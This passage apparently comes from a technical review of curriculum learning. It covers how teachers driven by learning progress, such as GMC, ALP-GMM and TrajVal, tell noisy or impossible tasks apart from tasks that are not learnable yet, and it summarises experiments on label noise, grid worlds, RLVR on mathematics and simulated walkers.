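Here d is the number of weights, gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, and mᵢ is its momentum before the current batch of observations. The scale sᵢ stops weights with very large gradients from dominating the score. It is the larger of two running averages, one of the squared gradient and the other of the squared weight multiplied by a constant. Because of the absolute value, observations that push against the current direction also add to the score.

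GMC resembles Autostep, which compares the latest error with a record of earlier ones to see whether they point the same way. Blad and colleagues regard Linke and colleagues' reward for weight change as the closest earlier work in reinforcement learning. That reward depends on the size of a change, while GMC also depends on whether successive changes agree.

The momentum of pure noise shrinks as the averaging window grows but never reaches exactly zero. The method also works only if noise has no consistent direction within the window, so a slow drift in the environment could still look like learning. Blad and colleagues note that the right window probably depends on the problem. In their tests, longer windows mainly moved the choice of tasks closer to an even split.

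#### Four levels of label noise

To test GMC on noise, Blad and colleagues trained an image classifier while a teacher chose which of four groups its next image came from. The groups contained one, two, three and four types of image. An image's correct label was drawn at random each time from the types in its group, so even a perfect classifier would be wrong on average 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% of the time, respectively.

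They compared GMC with random choice among the groups and with four other signals, including prediction error and the squared size of the gradient. Another, DeltaLoss, measured learning progress directly, as the absolute difference between a group's average losses in two successive training rounds, divided by the number of examples the group had received. They ran each method 20 times.

The teacher based on prediction error chose the noisiest group far too often. Blad and colleagues measured the effect on learning by the area under the test-loss curve during training, averaged equally over the groups and scaled so that random choice scored 1.00. Lower scores are better. On a set of small colour photographs, prediction error scored 1.23 and gradient size scored 1.07. GMC and DeltaLoss stayed at the level of random choice.

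GMC and DeltaLoss avoided the noise, but the classifier learned no better with them than with random choice. A signal of zero for every group would have done equally well, because the teacher's training included a term that pushed it towards an even split between groups. With GMC, the teacher slightly favoured the noisy groups at the end of training, because the gradients in the noise-free group had almost disappeared.

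A second experiment tested whether GMC could detect progress in tasks without noise. Each image now kept one arbitrary label from its group throughout training, so the classifier could in principle memorise every answer. Prediction error led the teacher to concentrate first on the group with the highest loss and last on the easiest. GMC led to almost the reverse order, and seemed to favour whichever group was improving fastest. DeltaLoss produced the same order as GMC, but its choices fluctuated more and the classifier learned more slowly. The classifier learned no faster with GMC than with random choice or prediction error. GMC can identify where a network is changing consistently, but Blad and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't separate useful learning from memorisation.

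#### Exploring a chain of rooms

GMC had a clearer benefit in MultiRoom, a grid world where an agent has to open a series of doors to reach a goal in the last room. The agent gets a reward only at the goal and can see only a small area in front of it. When it turns, new parts of the room come into view. The model's prediction error never disappears because earlier views don't contain enough information to predict the new ones, even though the room isn't random.

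Blad and colleagues compared an agent without an intrinsic reward, one with ICM, and one with ICM's networks but GMC as the reward. They used chains of two, three, four and six rooms, with 50 runs for each.

With two rooms, the agent didn't need help to explore, and ICM did slightly worse than no intrinsic reward. With three and four rooms, ICM helped, but GMC helped more. With six rooms, ICM's advantage over no intrinsic reward almost disappeared, while the agent with GMC still learned to reach the goal. Compared with the GMC agents, the ICM agents earned a larger share of their intrinsic reward from turning, turned more, and moved forward less.

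Since both agents used the same networks, this is good evidence that prediction error caused ICM's difficulty. It doesn't show that GMC is better than other measures of progress, because Blad and colleagues didn't run DeltaLoss or LPM in these mazes. They expect LPM could help there too.

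## Whether a task without measured progress is unlearnable

A student's scores on an unlearnable task can rise by chance, and a teacher can mistake this for progress. A teacher can also make the opposite mistake: because the scores on a task have stayed flat, it drops a task that the student would have learned with more practice. More data helps a teacher recognise a task whose outcomes are random, but it doesn't prevent the second mistake.

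### Why past scores can't separate D from E

In the five-task example, the student fails every attempt at D, which is impossible, and every attempt at E until it has mastered B. Until then, the teacher has only a list of zeros for each task, whether the student has attempted each one 100 times or 10,000 times. A rule that uses only these lists has to treat both tasks alike, so if it drops D after 500 failures, it also drops E after 500 failures. If the rule is partly random, it drops each with the same probability.

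Until the student masters B, its success rates on D and E are identical, and the tasks differ only in what the student could do later.

Many real tasks resemble E but have a tiny success rate instead of zero. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, the teacher needs about 3,000 failures in a row. Even an exact success rate would describe only the student's present ability, and the teacher needs to know how the student would do after practising something else. That information has to come from another source, such as results on related tasks, another student's experience, or a language model's estimate of what the practice will lead to.

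### What random practice costs

Most progress-based teachers choose some tasks at random, 20% of the total in ALP-GMM, so they don't drop E for good. How much random practice is needed to return to E depends on how many other tasks share it.

Suppose the student has just mastered B, and its success rate on E rises from 0 to 5%. It then needs an average of 20 attempts at E to succeed once. If the teacher picks E only during the 20% of practice that is random, and there are N tasks in total, the average wait for that first success is N / (0.2 × 0.05), or 100N episodes. The table shows what happens as the number of impossible tasks grows while A, B, C and E stay the same.

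| Tasks in total | E's share of practice | Average wait for a first success at E | Attempts at impossible tasks during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 500 episodes | 20 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 10,000 episodes | 1,920 |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 100,000 episodes | 19,920 |
| 10,000 | 0.002% | 1,000,000 episodes | 199,920 |

With 1,000 tasks and a chain of ten skills that each depend on the one before, the total wait would be about a million episodes. A single success may also be too little for a teacher to detect progress if it averages many attempts before comparing them.

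The other 80% of the practice is wasted too. Once the student has mastered B, only the coin task's scores still vary, so a teacher that follows absolute learning progress will mostly assign coin flips until scores on E start to vary.

A larger share of random tasks shortens the wait but takes practice away from tasks on which the student is improving. With 1,000 tasks, even a teacher that chose entirely at random would wait 20,000 episodes for the student's first success at E. In *Trying Again Instead of Trying Longer*, Portelas, Hofmann and Oudeyer (2020) found that ALP-GMM trained simulated walkers better with 10% random tasks than with 20%.

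### Regions that unlock their neighbours

Portelas and colleagues also tested ALP-GMM on an artificial task space in which some tasks depend on others. They calculated the reward from rules instead of training a real student. They divided a square into equal regions and locked all but one corner region. Tasks in locked regions gave no reward. In an open region, the reward rose by one with each new task, up to 100. After 75 tasks in an open region, its neighbours opened.

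They then divided the same square more finely, so a smaller part of it was open at the start. The table shows how three progress-based teachers ranked by the share of regions they unlocked. The third column gives the calculated average time random choice takes to place 75 tasks in the starting region.

| Regions | Locked at the start | Random choices needed to open the first neighbours | Result over 20 runs |
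|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 7,500 | Covar-GMM first, then RIAC, then ALP-GMM |
| 400 | 99.75% | 30,000 | Covar-GMM and RIAC ahead of ALP-GMM |
| 2,500 | 99.96% | 187,500 | Covar-GMM first, ALP-GMM ahead of RIAC |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 750,000 | Covar-GMM first, ALP-GMM ahead of RIAC |

Random choice did poorly in all the larger spaces. A progress-based teacher gains an advantage once one of its random tasks falls in the open region. It detects a reward there and sets more tasks nearby, some of which fall in the neighbouring regions once those regions open.

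The teacher can exploit this because neighbouring regions have similar settings, so progress in one helps predict where progress will come next. A list of unrelated tasks would not provide that clue. The test also favoured patience, since every locked region would open eventually. The space contained thousands of tasks like E and none like D. With simulated walkers, which faced many impossible tracks, ALP-GMM did better than Covar-GMM.

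### Plateaus and sudden improvement

Some learning curves stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply. In supervised learning, where a network trains on examples with known answers, researchers call this *grokking*. The network typically fits its training examples early but keeps failing on new ones until its performance on them suddenly improves. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies similar jumps in language models that train on automatically checked answers.

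The analysis covers tasks in which a model must carry out L steps in order and gets a reward only if the final result is right. In a simplified version, the model gets each step right with probability q and any mistake spoils the result, so the success rate is q to the power L. The table compares the success rates for a short task and a long one as q increases.

| Chance of getting one step right | Success rate, 5 steps | Success rate, 45 steps |
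|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.00000000000003 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.00004 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.009 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

As q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model learns much of what it needs for the long task, but a teacher that compares success rates would measure no progress on that task. As q rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the success rate jumps from 0.10 to 0.64. A signal based on differences, such as the DeltaLoss measure that Blad and colleagues compared with Gradient-Momentum Coupling, has the same problem if the loss reflects only final success. The signal stays near zero on the plateau, peaks during the jump and returns to zero afterwards. The teacher would therefore favour the task only after the improvement had begun.

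A more detailed score can reveal the hidden progress. If someone supplied a correct 45-step solution, the log-probability the model assigns to it would rise by about 21 as q went from 0.5 to 0.8. This doesn't help with grokking in supervised learning when the loss on new examples is itself flat.

#### When practice provides no training signal

A flat curve is weak evidence against a task if the student never had anything to learn from. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the strength of the training signal from a task of L steps is proportional to

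Δᴸ(1 − Δ)

where Δ is roughly the model's advantage over guessing on each step. For a long task, this is tiny until Δ is close to 1, so practising the long task directly teaches the model almost nothing. Shorter tasks give a usable signal much earlier and improve the same skill.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained on a task so hard that every attempt failed, so the gradient was zero throughout and the reward stayed flat. Because the model was never updated, the flat reward couldn't show how it would have responded to an easier version of the task.

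Huang and colleagues showed the difference with multiplication. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on numbers of a single length for 1,000 steps. With three or four digits, its accuracy passed 90% within 100 steps, and the skill carried over to neighbouring lengths. With five digits, accuracy stayed at zero for the whole run. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers when trained on each length separately, so the failure was specific to the smaller model practising five-digit multiplication directly.

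They also trained on mixtures of lengths without a teacher to choose among them. When the gaps between lengths were small, performance on each harder length began to rise rapidly shortly after it had improved substantially on the one before. When the gaps were large, performance on the next length stayed on a long plateau, and performance on the hardest stayed at zero throughout. A teacher that dropped every length with a flat curve would have removed the tasks that were about to become learnable.

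Easier versions of a task aren't always available. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studies problems that strong models never solve in repeated attempts before training. Models suddenly improve on some of these problems after hundreds or even thousands of training steps per problem, but adding loosely related problems doesn't reliably help. In the same work, rewarding partial success early in training and reusing earlier attempts gave promising results.

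A small share of random practice can't provide this much repetition. If a problem needs 1,000 training steps and is chosen 0.02% of the time, as E is in the 1,000-task example, the teacher will make about five million choices before the student has practised it enough.

### Problems that earn rewards but don't improve

The student may also get an occasional reward and still not learn. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, looked for such cases in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the model's answers. They called a problem hard if the model's initial success rate was below 10%. They called a hard problem unlearnable if it met two conditions:

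- The model answered it correctly at least once during training.
- When performance on separate validation problems had stopped improving, the model still got fewer than 10% of 32 attempts right.

They tested three models on school and competition mathematics: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's parameter count in billions. The two smaller sets of problems came from a collection called MATH, and Qwen2.5-3B trained on DeepScaleR, which has about 40,000 problems.

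Chen and colleagues trained each model three times and counted a problem as learnable or unlearnable only if all three runs gave the same result. The table gives percentages of the hard problems. The last column, calculated by subtracting the other three from 100%, covers problems that the model learned in some runs but not in others.

| Model | Unlearnable | Learnable | No correct answer in at least one run | Changed group between runs |
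|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2 | 25.6 | 23.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9 | 31.6 | 37.7 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 14.2 | 47.2 | 21.9 |

The unlearnable problems thus had success rates that were low but above zero. A strict band of 10% to 90% would exclude them, but it would also exclude the learnable problems, which started equally low. Dynamic sampling, a looser filter that keeps any question with both right and wrong answers, would often include them. With a success rate of 5% and eight answers per question, it keeps a question about a third of the time. Chen and colleagues used this filter, so their unlearnable problems are a clear case of mixed results that didn't lead to learning. A teacher based on learning progress would correctly give these problems little practice.

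The problems that were never answered correctly are the ones that resemble D and E. They made up about a quarter to a half of the hard problems, and Chen and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. Their study therefore doesn't show whether a success rate of zero means a problem is unlearnable.

#### Attempts to make them learnable

Chen and colleagues first tested whether the models saw too few correct answers. They generated 32 answers per problem instead of eight, then trained on one correct answer and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier correct answers when necessary. The learnable problems no longer had more correct answers than the unlearnable ones, and the models learned them more slowly, but they still didn't improve on the unlearnable ones. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with 64 answers each, didn't help either.

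They also trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model from the same family. The model improved on easy and learnable problems, but hardly at all on the unlearnable ones. The larger model had solved these problems, so they were not impossible in themselves.

Other tests ruled out two technical explanations. Relaxing the limits on how far training can change the model made no difference, and wrong answers did not appear to cancel out the effect of correct ones.

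Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model represents these problems in a flawed way. They calculated each problem's gradient from correct answers. The gradients for unlearnable problems pointed in different directions from those for other problems, so training on other problems was unlikely to help. Another language model rated the reasoning behind correct answers as worse on unlearnable problems. In one example, the model being trained confused an area with a volume, multiplied by one eighth without justification and still reached the right answer. Rewarding such an answer reinforces the faulty reasoning behind it.

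This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because poor reasoning could cause the unusual gradients instead of being a sign of the same flaw. Attempts to repair the representation during reinforcement learning also failed. New problems with the same structure produced little improvement. The model easily learned simpler parts of the original problems but still couldn't combine them. Leaving the unlearnable problems until the end of the curriculum didn't help, and performance on the validation problems fell when the unlearnable ones were added.

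Two models that had trained on another 20 billion tokens before reinforcement learning had more similar gradients on difficult problems. Chen and colleagues present this extra training as promising but did not test whether it made the unlearnable problems learnable.

No intervention in the study clearly solved the problem, but with longer training, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while validation performance fell. The model was probably memorising answers, which is nearly the reverse of grokking. A reward curve that is flat at the end of an ordinary run may therefore still rise with more training, even if that training does more harm than good.

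### Looking beyond current performance

#### A short trial run

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, estimate how a task will respond to training by trying some training first. Their method, TrajVal, works in four steps:

1. It measures the model's success rate on every task.
2. It trains a copy of the model on a small random sample, usually 512 tasks.
3. It measures the trained copy's success rate on every task, including those outside the sample.
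4. It gives each task a score of (1 − early success) × improvement, or zero if the success rate has not risen.

The third step can show that practice on other tasks has made a task easier. If the trial run happened to teach B, a rise in the success rate on E would distinguish E from D.

To check this, Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks with almost the same starting success rate and split each group in half by how much that rate had improved in the trial run. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each half separately. The table shows the results for the tasks with the lowest starting rates. Final performance is the best accuracy on separate test problems.

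| Tasks | Average starting success | Average improvement in trial run | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, less improvement | 0.15% | 1.4 points | 0.338 |
| Mathematics, more improvement | 0.16% | 10.8 points | 0.434 |
| Logic, less improvement | 0% | 0.3 points | 0.124 |
| Logic, more improvement | 0% | 8.2 points | 0.152 |

Tasks with the same record of near-total failure can therefore differ in how useful they are, and a short period of training can reveal some of the difference. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each result averages only two runs. In mathematics, average accuracy over all of training was 0.355 against 0.338, a much smaller difference than in best accuracy.

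Using TrajVal to choose tasks for a full training run raised the same model's best mathematics accuracy to 0.411, from 0.397 with random choice. A simpler version that used only the starting success rate reached 0.408, so most of this gain didn't depend on measuring improvement. The model learned faster with the full method, matching the best result of random choice in 66% of the steps, compared with 86% for the simpler version.

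A task that stays flat in the trial run keeps a minimum weight of 0.05, while one that rises from 0 to 10.8% gets about 0.51, or ten times as much practice. These weights don't change during the main run, so TrajVal would give little practice to a task that became learnable only after the trial.

#### Difficulty after adaptation

Another approach gives the student time to work out a task before judging its difficulty. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trains an agent that remembers its earlier attempts and can change its behaviour without changing its network's weights. The agent attempts each goal in a series of H episodes, and only the last K count towards the difficulty:

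difficulty = 1 − average success rate over the last K episodes

Suppose an agent spends ten episodes learning to open a door, then succeeds in six of the next ten. If only the last ten count, the difficulty is 0.4. A teacher that measured only the first attempts would treat the goal as unlearnable.

The ULEE method chooses goals with a difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. Running a whole series for every possible goal would take too long, so a second network predicts the difficulty from recent results. Another agent searches for goals that this network predicts will be hard.

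Pappalardo trained the agent in grid worlds with several rooms and tested it on new tasks. After 20 episodes, it had reached more than twice as many goals as either an agent that acted at random or one trained with an established method for learning varied skills. A version that measured difficulty from immediate performance did worse, and the gap grew on harder sets of tasks. This supports judging a task after the agent has had time to adapt, although the results come from four runs per method.

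The approach recognises tasks that the student can work out within one series of attempts. A task that first needs thousands of episodes of practice on something else stays at a difficulty of 1, the same as an impossible task. In two of the three test environments, the agent earned nothing on 60% of the tasks even after adapting. A coin flip has a difficulty of 0.5 and stays in the band.

#### A second run with the first run's history

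In *Trying Again Instead of Trying Longer*, Portelas and colleagues train a simulated walker with ALP-GMM for 10 million steps and save the clusters of tasks on which it made progress. They then train an untrained walker for another 10 million steps, using the saved clusters as its curriculum.

In the most successful version for short-legged walkers, the teacher moves to the next set of clusters when the new walker earns as much reward as the old one did at that stage. It also runs ALP-GMM alongside the saved curriculum, in case the new walker develops differently, and sets only 2% of tasks at random. The table shows the percentage of test tracks the walkers mastered, averaged over 30 runs.

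| Teacher | Short legs | Normal legs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.5 | 20.9 |
| ALP-GMM for 20 million steps | 10.2 | 38.6 |
| Saved clusters alone | 13.4 | 43.5 |
| Saved clusters with ALP-GMM | 19.0 | 41.6 |
| Expert curriculum | 20.1 | 27.2 |

For walkers with short legs, the combined method nearly doubled the result of ALP-GMM in the same total number of steps and came close to the expert curriculum. Restarting the walker's training also mattered, since a walker that kept its training from the first run mastered only 11.4% of the tracks with the combined method.

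The saved history can separate E from D because it shows what a similar student eventually learned, but this works only if the first student succeeds in learning. In 16 of the 30 first runs with short legs, the walker ended with an average score of zero on the test tracks, although identical walkers learned some of the same tracks in other runs. Those failures left few useful clusters to save, so the second run still needed ALP-GMM to look for learning progress during that run.
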